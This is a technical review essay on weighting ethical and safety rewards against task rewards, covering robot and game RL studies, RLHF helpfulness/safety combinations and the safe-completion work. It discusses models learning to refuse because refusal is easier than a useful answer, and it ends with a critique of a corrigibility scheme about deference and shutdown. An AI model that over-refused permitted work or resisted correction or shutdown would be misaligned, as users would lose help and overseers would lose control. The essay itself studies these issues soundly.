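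The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that agents with almost the same average score and violation rate can differ in their worst episodes, so a designer who cares about each episode has to train and test for that. The choice of method mattered much less for a strict ban, as expected, because an average violation rate close to zero leaves little room for bad episodes. Singh and colleagues also conclude that the per-episode method keeps its limit "at no cost in mean return", which is harder to establish with three seeds. Compared with the agent without ethical training, the per-episode agent lost 2.90 ± 1.06 points and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.72 ± 1.70, so the study could have missed a difference of a point or more between them.

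### When safe episodes are rare

Results from one game also can't show whether the worst episodes can be controlled in other tasks. In No Killing, the agent could farm instead of hunting, so it could score well without harming any creature. Tetteh and Fleming studied simulated robots in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks, some of which offer no such easy alternative. A robot incurs a cost at each step on which it violates a safety condition, and the limit is a total cost of 25 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

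In one study, researchers trained robots to navigate among hazards using five standard algorithms for constrained problems. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Averaging explains only part of this, because eight of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the limit on average. The exception was the CPO algorithm on one task, where its cost averaged 19 overall but 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. It earned a return of 2.9 on that task, while three other algorithms earned about 25.

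Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger methods on two of these tasks. One added the remaining allowance to the state, as in Sauté RL. Others raised the multiplier in response to the worst recent episodes or predicted the whole range of future costs for each action. None brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. As the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero while the worst episodes remained several times over the limit.

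The results were better for simulated robots that had to run without exceeding a speed limit. On the two running tasks with the worst initial results, several methods kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit and preserved the return. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method that the researchers gave a stricter average limit than the real one.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the safe episodes explain the difference. The runners often produced episodes that were both safe and high in return, so training could make them more common. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either had low returns or occurred too rarely. They examined this explanation by varying the number of hazards in one navigation task, but used only one seed.

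## Ranking several moral values, and several agents

A hospital robot may have several moral aims, such as not injuring people, keeping records private and letting patients sleep. If the designer ranks these aims and then adds up their weighted rewards, each aim needs a weight large enough that everything ranked below it can't outweigh it. The weights can therefore grow quickly from the lowest rank to the highest.

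In an invented case with three ranked objectives, policies differ by up to 100 on each, and the smallest difference that matters is 1. The third-ranked objective gets a weight of 1. A loss of 1 on the second could bring a gain of 100 on the third, so the second needs a weight above 100. A loss of 1 on the first could bring a gain of 100 on both of the others, worth about $100 \times 100 + 100 = 10{,}100$ after weighting, so the first needs a weight above that. Each further rank multiplies the required top weight by about 101. With five ranks, the top weight must exceed about 103 million.

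These weights are for the worst case, in which some policy scores exactly 1 lower on a high objective and the full 100 higher on every lower one. Many environments have no such policy, so much smaller weights are enough.

### Value systems

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends ethical embedding from one moral value to a ranked list, called a value system. The list includes the agent's own task as the value of achievement, a term from Schwartz's ten basic human values. The researchers hold that the end doesn't justify the means, so the designer may not rank achievement first, but may rank it above some of the other values. For example, a car could put safety first, then arriving, then comfort.

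Each value has one reward, which is positive for praiseworthy actions, negative for blameworthy ones and zero for the rest. A policy is ethical if it comes first in the lexicographic order of the values. A finite environment always has such a policy. Under the group's earlier definition, which required the most praise and the fewest violations at once, an ethical policy might not exist. The drawback of the new definition is that praise and blame for the same value offset each other, so a good deed can cancel a violation.

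The researchers prove that every finite environment has a set of positive weights for which all optimal policies are ethical. They repeat the argument for a single moral value. They merge all the values below the top one into a single weighted reward, treat that reward as the task, and find a weight for the top value that is high enough to preserve its priority. The merged reward can vary more widely with each value added to it, which is why worst-case weights multiply.

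Their smallest example has one state and four actions. The third reward ranks highest, followed by the first and then the second. The first two sets of weights below are theirs, and the equal weights are added for comparison.

| Action | Rewards | Weights 10, 1, 100 | Weights 3, 1, 4 | Weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, −1 | −46 | 15 | 8 |
| B | 1, −2, 8 | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| C | 4, 3, 8 | **843** | **47** | **15** |
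| D | 5, 3, 2 | 253 | 26 | 10 |

The correct order is C, B, D, A. All three sets of weights put C first, so they pass the best-policy test, which is all the researchers require. Equal weights fail the ranking test because they put B last instead of second.

Ranking the same rewards differently can change the best action. If the first reward ranked first and the third reward ranked second, D would be the ethical choice, and weights of 7, 1 and 1 would select it with a score of 40 against 39 for C. If the second reward ranked second instead, A would be the ethical choice, and weights of 7, 4 and 1 would select it.

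### Finding the weights by linear programming

With one moral value, the designer only has to compare the ethical-optimal policy with a single runner-up. With several values, that may not be enough, because one policy may score higher than the ethical-optimal policy when the weight on safety is too low, and a different one may do so when the weight on comfort is too low. The 2023 algorithm therefore checks all the competing policies together.

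It first computes the part of the convex hull that belongs to positive weights. It then sorts those policies by the ranking and takes the first, whose value vector is $\mathbf{V}^*$. Finally, it solves a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^* \geq \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V} + \epsilon$$

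The inequality must hold for every other vector $\mathbf{V}$ on that part of the hull. The term $\epsilon$ is a small margin. All weights must be positive, and the weight on achievement is 1. If episodes can begin in several states, the inequalities must hold for each starting state.

The hull doesn't depend on the ranking, so a designer who reorders the values only has to repeat the last two steps. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed the steps on artificial grids with one dimension for each objective. On a grid seven squares wide with seven objectives, computing the hull took nearly five hours, and the other two steps together took about a hundredth of a second. With four objectives at the same width, the hull took six seconds, partly because the grid has 2,401 states instead of 823,543. Of the 64 combinations of width and number of objectives that they tried, 13 took more than ten hours.

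### Safety, comfort and arriving on time

The researchers then applied the method to a car on a small simulated street. The car receives a reward of 14 for reaching its destination and −1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It also receives −10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and −10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy patch. Two pedestrians choose their crossings at random and sometimes pause on the way.

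With safety ranked first, comfort second and achievement last, the relevant part of the hull contains 14 policies. The ethical policy scores 6 on achievement and 0 on both moral values, safety and comfort, so the car arrives without hitting anybody or touching a bump. The policy that maximises achievement alone scores 10 on achievement, but −20 and −7.5 on the two moral values. The linear programme gave weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a simple Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy using these weights.

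Safety ranks highest but has the lowest weight. This is consistent with the theorem, because the weights only have to put the ethical policy ahead of 13 others on this street. But the same weights would be dangerous elsewhere. The weighted penalty is $0.75 \times 10 = 7.5$ for a bump and $0.55 \times 10 = 5.5$ for a pedestrian. If the car had to choose between one bump and one pedestrian, with everything else equal, it would hit the pedestrian.

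The linear programme's objective does not penalise such weights. It minimises the weighted total of the ethical policy, which is $6 + 0.75 \times 0 + 0.55 \times 0 = 6$ and stays at 6 whatever the weights on comfort and safety. Weights of 10 for comfort and 100 for safety would follow the ranking and give the same total. They would also satisfy every inequality, because no policy does better than 0 on either value.

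Unavoidable harm causes the opposite problem. If even the safest policy had a safety value of −2, raising the weight on safety would lower the total without limit, so the programme would have no minimum. Minimising the weights themselves would give a definite answer in both cases, but those weights might not suit another street.

The car is also a weak test of ranking one moral value above another, because the same policy is best for both safety and comfort, so swapping the two would change nothing. Moving achievement above comfort could make a difference, because the car would then cross a bump whenever this saved time without endangering anybody. The journal version of the work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the car's ethical behaviour differs with the ordering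 of the values.

### Norms with exceptions

A ranking of values determines which reward comes first, but the designer still has to decide which actions each reward penalizes. This is hard when norms have exceptions and depend on definitions. For example, a driver may not proceed at a red light, but in some places may turn right if it is safe, so the designer also has to define "safe".

Emery Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, to check whether an agent's action is forbidden. At each step, software translates the agent's situation and the norms into logical statements. Some norms state what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Others define terms, such as counting a move within a metre of another object as unsafe. The logic is defeasible, meaning that an exception can override a general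 rule. The agent gets a fixed penalty if the prover concludes that its action is forbidden, and 0 otherwise.

In the Pac-Man experiment, Neufeld's norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, defined eating a person as not benevolent, and counted a blue ghost as a person. The prover derived the ban on eating ghosts from these statements.

Neufeld compared a weighted sum of the penalty and the game score with thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The threshold was 0, which amounts to a strict order because penalties are never positive. If a fully ethical policy exists, the best policy under either method is ethical-optimal, as long as the weighted sum gives the penalty a high enough weight.

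Since both methods learned the same policy, each row below for an agent trained on the norms covers both. Neufeld also tested the agents with a filter that blocked forbidden actions during play:

| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game only | 0.851 | 68.5% | 442 |
| Trained on the norms as well | 0.142 | 82.0% | 434 |
| Trained on the game only, with filter | 0 | 46.6% | 25 |
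| Trained on the norms as well, with filter | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448 |

Training on the norms removed five-sixths of the violations. The same agent with the filter ate almost no ghosts and scored higher, so most of the remaining violations were avoidable. The policy the agent had learned in 9,000 games was therefore not ethical-optimal, and the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that hasn't reached the optimum. The filter alone prevented violations but made the agent much worse at the game. The filter intervenes only when the agent is about to do something forbidden, so an agent that never trained with the norms doesn't plan around them.

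In a larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld replaced the table of estimates with a formula based on a few features of the situation. The weighted-sum agent ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for an agent without norms. The lexicographic agent stayed at its starting point, where it couldn't break a norm.

Neufeld then added a permission to eat the blue ghost. The prover applied it at once, but the weighted-sum agent kept avoiding both ghosts because its features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. With a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

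### Conflicting norms and duties after a violation

Two norms can also conflict. Neufeld's example is a parent driving a dying child to hospital. One norm forbids speeding, but the duty to save the child requires it and has priority. The prover derives that the parent ought to speed, so speeding brings no penalty. This seems right because the parent didn't create the emergency.

It seems less right when the agent caused the conflict. Suppose a robot promises its only dose of a medicine to two wards. If the first promise has priority, delivering to that ward counts as full compliance, and the robot gets no penalty for letting the second ward down. It therefore has no incentive to avoid making incompatible promises, unless another norm forbids that. Neufeld suggests that such an agent should perhaps be penalised whatever it does, though by different amounts, and leaves open how to tell conflicts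 the agent caused from those it didn't.

Some duties arise only when another duty is violated. Someone who breaks a promise, for example, ought to apologise. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and Roderick Chisholm gave the classic example in 1963. Suppose an agent has three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It ought to do $a$, and if it doesn't, it ought to do $b$. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do $a$ implies that $b$ and $c$ are both forbidden. The prover treats the one-action limit as a rule without exceptions, so it defeats the duty to do $b$, which is an ordinary rule that others can override. The agent gets the same penalty for $b$ as for $c$, so it has no moral reason to prefer $b$.

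The problem is smaller when the second duty comes later. If a robot knocks somebody down, the next state can include the fact that a person is on the floor, and an ordinary norm can require the robot to call for help in that state. A penalty for failing to call is safer than a reward for calling, because a reward would offset part of the penalty for the collision.

Neufeld proposes grading each penalty by how much of the normative system the agent violates. This would help with both problems, but it would lose the result that the penalty's size doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, which holds only because every violation carries the same penalty. Once penalties differ, their ratios determine how many minor violations outweigh a serious one. If a serious violation must outweigh any number of minor ones, the penalties have to grow with rank, as the weights on ranked values do.

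### What replaces the best policy when several agents learn

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each can depend on what the others do. Researchers model this as a Markov game, in which each agent has its own rewards and the next state depends on all their actions. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead of an optimal policy. This is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The moral target is a best-ethical equilibrium, in which no agent could change only its own policy and get more ethical reward, or do better on its own task while staying ethical.

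For ethical embedding to work here, each agent must have a dominant policy, meaning one that is best whatever the other agents do. The policy must be dominant first on the ethical reward and then, among the ethical policies, on the agent's own task. If it is, a large enough ethical weight makes it dominant for the combined reward too, so each agent can learn it without predicting what the others will do.

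Otherwise, a large ethical weight may not be enough, as an invented case shows. Two hospital robots can lift a fallen bed off a patient, but only together. A robot that tries to lift misses one delivery, which would have earned it a reward of 1, and each robot gets an ethical reward of 1 if the bed is lifted. With an ethical weight of 5, each robot scores 4 if both lift and 0 if neither does, and a robot that lifts alone scores −1. Lifting together is an equilibrium, but so is doing nothing, because neither robot gains by being the only one to lift. Raising the weight to 500 raises the score for lifting together to 499, but a robot that lifts alone still scores −1, so the robots may still learn to do nothing.

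Calculating the weight requires a second assumption, that an agent needs the strongest incentive when the others already behave ethically. The exact method fixes the other agents' policies at the ethical ones, computes a weight for each agent as if it were alone, and uses the largest weight for all of them. The assumption suits tasks that some of the agents can complete for all, such as rescuing a child from a shallow pond, where one rescuer is enough.

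### Sharing apples

The main test is a gathering game in which agents of unequal ability collect apples and need a certain number to survive. They can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, −1 for each apple it donates, and −1 for each step on which it has too few apples to survive. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple and −1 for taking from the box without needing to.

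A donation brings a reward of $0.7w$ and a penalty of 1, so it produces an immediate net loss when the ethical weight $w$ is below about 1.43. An agent that takes an apple it doesn't need and then donates it back loses 1 in ethical reward and regains 0.7. If the ethical reward for donating were 2 instead, the agent could increase its ethical total by repeatedly taking the same apple out of the box and putting it back.

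In a version with two agents that each needed ten apples, the weaker agent failed to survive in 60 per cent of test runs when there was no ethical reward. The exact method gave a weight of 2.6 for the weaker agent and 1.6 for the stronger one. When both agents had a weight of 2.6, they both survived in all 50 runs.

The exact method doesn't scale to larger games, so Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed an approximate one in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025). They first train the agents with a multi-agent version of Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic PPO, putting the ethical reward first. This gives a reference for how much ethical reward the agents can achieve. They then search for the lowest weight at which ordinary training comes close to that reference. They start with a range from 0 to 10, train at the midpoint, 5, and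 keep the lower half if the agents' total ethical return is within 4 points of the reference, or the upper half if it isn't. After six rounds the range is narrower than 0.2, and they use its upper end.

They tried this on a game with five agents, each of which needed 40 apples within 500 steps. Efficient agents succeeded in 85 per cent of their attempts to pick up an apple, and inefficient ones in 15 per cent. After choosing the weight, the researchers trained new agents independently of one another:

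| | Two of five agents efficient | Four of five agents efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight found | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All five survive, no ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| All five survive, ethical weight applied | 100% | 98% |

A weight of 5 reduced the agents' success at their own task and only slightly improved their ethical return, so Mayoral-Macau and colleagues look for the lowest sufficient weight.

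These are good results for collective survival, but the acceptance test adds up all the agents' ethical returns. The sum can hide large differences in who bears the harm, much as an average over episodes hides when it occurs. In the game with four efficient agents, the total was almost the same as in the reference, about 29, but the inefficient agent's own return fell from −7.9 to −18.1. Since this agent loses a point for every step below the survival threshold, it presumably reached safety much later.

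The approximate method also has no formal guarantee. The researchers assume that every weight above some threshold works and every weight below it fails. A single unlucky training run could send the search into the wrong half of the range, and a very large weight might fail the test because it makes learning harder. Each search needs six training runs of about 70 million steps each.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

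All these methods require the designer to fix a ranking in advance. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) instead learn the weights from people's judgements in *MORAL*. They argue that hand-written rewards leave out norms people follow without stating, and that a single learned reward makes it hard to balance the views of experts who disagree.

Their method has two stages. In the first, each expert demonstrates the task, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. In the second, the agent trains on a weighted sum of these rewards, to which the designer can add a hand-written one for the main task. At intervals, it shows an expert two of its own runs and asks which is better. If $\mathbf{r}(i)$ and $\mathbf{r}(j)$ are the total rewards from two runs, the method assumes that the expert prefers run $i$ with probability

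$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(i)}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(i)} + e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(j)}}$$

If the weighted totals are 3 and 2, for example, the probability is 73 per cent. The method begins by treating all weights within a limit as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every answer. To keep the number of questions low, it looks for pairs of runs for which either answer would rule out many possible weights.

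In one experiment, an agent had 75 steps in a small burning building with six lost people. One reward was for its main task, spending time at a fire extinguisher, and the other came from 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. Peschl and colleagues used a simulated expert with a lexicographic order: it always preferred the run with more people saved and considered time at the extinguisher only in a tie. The agent was learning a weighted sum, but after 10 questions to the expert it reliably saved everyone, and after 25 it also made good use of the remaining time. This fits the theorem on ranked values.

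The main objection is that comparisons reveal what the experts prefer, which may not be what is right. Peschl and colleagues accept that a technical method alone cannot determine which values an agent should have. Rare harm is also a practical problem. If a robot injures somebody once in 10,000 shifts, 25 comparisons between its own runs will almost certainly include no injury, so the answers will provide almost no information about how much weight an injury should have.

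### Choosing the weights after training

Another option is to train for many sets of weights and let the user choose later. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon review such methods from an ethical perspective in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2024). Many of these methods use a neural network that takes the weights as an input, so that one network can follow different priorities. The user can then respond to new information or changed circumstances without retraining the agent.

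Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a passenger with back pain who isn't in a hurry and sets weights of 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. As the car approaches a speed bump, the rewards for these three values are −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 if it brakes, and 5, −0.2 and −1 if it accelerates. The weighted sum is 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car brakes. If the passenger changed the weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the sums would be 0.59 for braking and 1.64 for accelerating, and the car would accelerate.

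Letting a passenger set the weights is reasonable for the passenger's own comfort, but a moral priority usually protects other people. A pedestrian has no say in the weights, and a passenger who is late for work has an incentive to lower the safety weight. The designer could set a minimum for that weight, but would then face the original problem of working out how high it must be.

### Reasons instead of weights

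*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an agent that derives its obligations from reasons. The agent learns rules that connect morally relevant facts with duties. For instance, if somebody has fallen into the water, that is a reason to rescue them. The agent learns these rules case by case from feedback on its conduct, then pursues its task in ways that conform to the duties it recognises.

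The case for this design is that the agent's conduct can be justified, because each moral decision has an identifiable reason. Reasons also allow priorities to depend on context. For example, a promise to deliver a parcel may give way to a rescue without ranking last in every situation.

However, if the person who judges the agent's conduct overlooks a reason or consistently favours the wrong one, the agent learns the same mistake. Someone must also still decide which reason prevails when reasons conflict, so the method spreads the ranking over many cases but doesn't remove it. Risk is a further difficulty, because a rule that applies when somebody is in the water doesn't cover a route with a one in a thousand chance of knocking somebody in. The agent needs either a probability above which the risk counts as a reason, which works like the tolerance in a lexicographic algorithm, or a way to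 weigh the risk against the delivery.

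## Combining helpfulness and safety rewards in language models

Developers who train chat models also have to combine several rewards into one. They want a model to answer the user's question without helping anyone cause harm, but these aims conflict for some requests. Developers often score each response separately for helpfulness and safety, then combine the two scores into a single number and train the model to increase it. Helpfulness corresponds to the individual reward and safety to the ethical reward.

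### Learned scores

No formula measures helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores a response to a given prompt. People compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the network until preferred responses tend to get higher scores. The usual method assumes, as Peschl and colleagues did, that the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other.

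These scores are only estimates. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one network on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harm. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on such scores. Over three rounds, the networks agreed with people's preferences on 74 to 78 per cent of test pairs.

Formally, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode usually ends after one response. There are far too many possible responses to try them all. Training starts from a model that already writes fluent text and gradually shifts its probabilities. Nobody expects it to find the best response to every prompt, so theorems about the optimal policy are less reassuring here than in a small grid world.

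Developers also limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything people have judged. With $r$ as the combined reward, training usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of that difference. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

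$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An exponential is never zero, so no finite weight on safety can eliminate a response that the starting model might give. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a safe response and an unsafe one, and the unsafe one scores 1 point lower. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the unsafe response about once in 22,000 times. With a gap of 2 points, that falls to about once in 485 million. A developer can make the unsafe response as rare as they like but can't rule it out, just as no fixed weight stopped the hospital robot from cutting slightly into people's space.

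### Sums, gates and products

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. The Detailed response gives full instructions, while the Overview response describes common methods in general terms and explains how owners can protect themselves. On scales from 0 to 1, suppose Detailed scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and Overview scores 0.5 and 0.8. Let $h$ be the helpfulness score and $s$ the safety score. Three simple rules then give three different results:

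| Rule | Formula | Detailed | Overview | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $h + s$ | 1.4 | 1.3 | Detailed |
| Gate | $s$ if $s < 0.5$, otherwise $h$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | Overview |
| Product | $h \times s$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |

The safety weight and the gate's threshold matter as much as the choice of rule. If safety had a weight above 1.25, Overview would also win under the sum. If the gate's threshold were 0.3, both responses would pass and Detailed would win on helpfulness.

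None of these rules gives safety strict priority. Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. Strict priority for safety would rank it first, but all three rules rank it last. It scores 1.1 under the sum and 0.1 under both the gate and the product.

Meta used a gate for its Llama 2 models in 2023, replacing the helpfulness score with the safety score when the safety score fell below a threshold. The simple version above has a flaw, because it ranks responses by scores that measure different things. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.4 can outrank a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1.

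Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a rule that avoids this problem when a developer applies it to safety. It always counts the higher-priority score and adds the other only if the higher-priority score reaches a threshold $t$:

$$r = s + \begin{cases} h & \text{if } s \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold $t$ of 0.5, Overview scores 1.3, the refusal 1.1 and Detailed 0.4. Every response that passes scores at least $t$ and every response that fails scores less, so a failing response can never outrank a passing one. The rule therefore protects a minimum standard of safety, but among responses that pass, a gain in helpfulness can still make up for a loss in safety, which is why Overview outranks the safer refusal.

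Liu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics, not safety. They wanted the model to prioritize correct answers over keeping answers to at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Short answers were much easier to learn than correct ones. In one run with equal weights, the model reached almost the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. With a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

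Counting length only for correct answers worked better. With the normalisation that Liu and colleagues recommend, accuracy on that test rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. They intended this trade-off, since limiting length was the lower priority.

The difficulty of each aim therefore matters as well as its weight if the learner never reaches the optimum. The same could happen with safety, because refusing is an easier way to be safe than giving a useful answer within limits. A model might learn to refuse long before it learns to write something like the Overview response, even if Overview has the higher combined score.

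### Safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 using the product of a helpfulness reward and a safety reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that earlier models learned to judge the request and either comply fully or refuse. This worked poorly when the user's intent was unclear. For example, OpenAI's o3 refused an openly suspicious request for details about igniting fireworks material but answered a more technical request for the same information.

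Their method scores the response instead, with the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The helpfulness score $h$ and the safety score $s$ both lie between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. Borderline responses get intermediate safety scores, and for these the product still allows trade-offs. The logarithm of the product is a sum, $\log h + \log s$, so doubling the helpfulness score makes up for halving the safety score.

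The product also creates an unwanted tie between a refusal with no helpfulness and the most dangerous response, since both score 0. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by also counting indirect help, so a refusal can earn a high helpfulness score if it explains the reason and offers a safe alternative. This also gives the model something useful to learn when it can't safely answer directly.

To test the method, they trained two models that differed only in whether they were trained to give refusals or safe completions. They tested the models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade four responses to each prompt. Safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety was similar on other prompts, apart from a small decline for malicious requests about illicit activity. Among safe responses to malicious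 prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

That rise is less impressive than it sounds, because a bare refusal scores 1 point and a response with safety information scores 2. A model could therefore gain a point by adding a few useful sentences to each refusal. The results on severity are more informative. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses and 42.7 per cent of o3's as moderately or highly harmful. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

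The experiments support scoring responses instead of training models to refuse certain requests. They don't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding or gating them, because the two matched models also learned from different example answers, and neither combined the same scores in another way.

### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues instead treated safety as a constraint. Their network for harm gives each response a cost $C$. Comparisons between responses would leave its zero point arbitrary, since adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. They therefore also asked people whether each response was harmful, and trained the network to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

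Their original goal was to maximise helpfulness with a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \leq 0$$

$R$ is the helpfulness score, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $d$ is a margin that the developer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit, as in constrained MDPs, so at any moment the model trains on $R - \lambda C$. An unsafe response can still score higher than a safe one if it is helpful enough for the current $\lambda$.

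This limit is weaker than an average limit of zero collisions for the hospital robot, because safe responses have negative costs and can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of −0.9, which satisfies the limit for any $d$ up to 0.9. Markov's inequality doesn't apply here, because it requires costs that are never negative.

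Dai and colleagues nevertheless got good results. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of responses that people judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and people also found the final model more helpful. The improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new human judgements, and from the second round the researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

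Judging helpfulness and safety separately also helped. People agreed with one another 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety when they judged each separately. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than that of a model trained with separate scores.

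Dai and colleagues also compared their method with weighted sums of the form $R - \nu C$, using seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured safety too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting responses worse than those produced with the learned multiplier.

In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would give the same trade-off at the optimum. The advantage must therefore come from how the weight changed during training, or from gaps between the fixed weights tested, which jump from 2 to 5. The first explanation is plausible because training never reaches the optimum, but seven weights aren't enough to tell which is right.

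*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this design to models that also take images. It also divides the combined training signal by $1 + \lambda$, which prevents a high multiplier from making the updates very large. Helpfulness still has little influence while the multiplier is high. If $\lambda$ rises to 9, for example, helpfulness counts for 10 per cent and safety for 90 per cent. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead.

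*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit, then requires it to pass a separate safety test. The test reduces the risk of approving a model that only seemed to meet its limit during training. The paper reports that, in experiments with three small language models, the method produced safe models with high probability.

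*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two further successors. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of their average, which more directly addresses the problem of safe responses offsetting harmful ones. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost when the model generates a response. A developer could change the balance without retraining, but the safety of the output would depend on every deployment using the right setting.

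### Schemes that claim a lexicographic order

Several recent proposals explicitly put safety first. One is *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), where "corrigible" means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives an agent five utilities, in this order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

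Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

The weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, with minimum gaps between some of them. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy these conditions. Nayebi proves that, in a game with a single decision, every optimal policy under such weights defers to people, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects.

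This is a best-policy guarantee, like the one for ethical embedding, and has a similar weakness. The weight on irreversible effects has to grow as the smallest possible penalty shrinks. If the smallest penalty is 0.001, the weight must exceed 2,000, and if the effects can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

The extension to several decisions is much more restrictive. With $B$ as the largest possible size of the task utility, the theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed

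$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\right)$$

The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than four times $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1/8, which requires a discount factor below 1/9. At that level, a reward two steps away counts for about 1 per cent of an immediate one. Increasing all the weights together doesn't help, because both sides grow by the same factor. As stated, the theorem doesn't apply to agents that plan far ahead.

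Nayebi also argues that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a class that includes some where it can tamper with its own reward. But Nayebi's agent also maximises the discounted sum of one number, so any advantage must come from what the five utilities measure, such as deference, and not from keeping them separate. The main results are mathematical, and training a language model this way would first require reliable measures of all five utilities.

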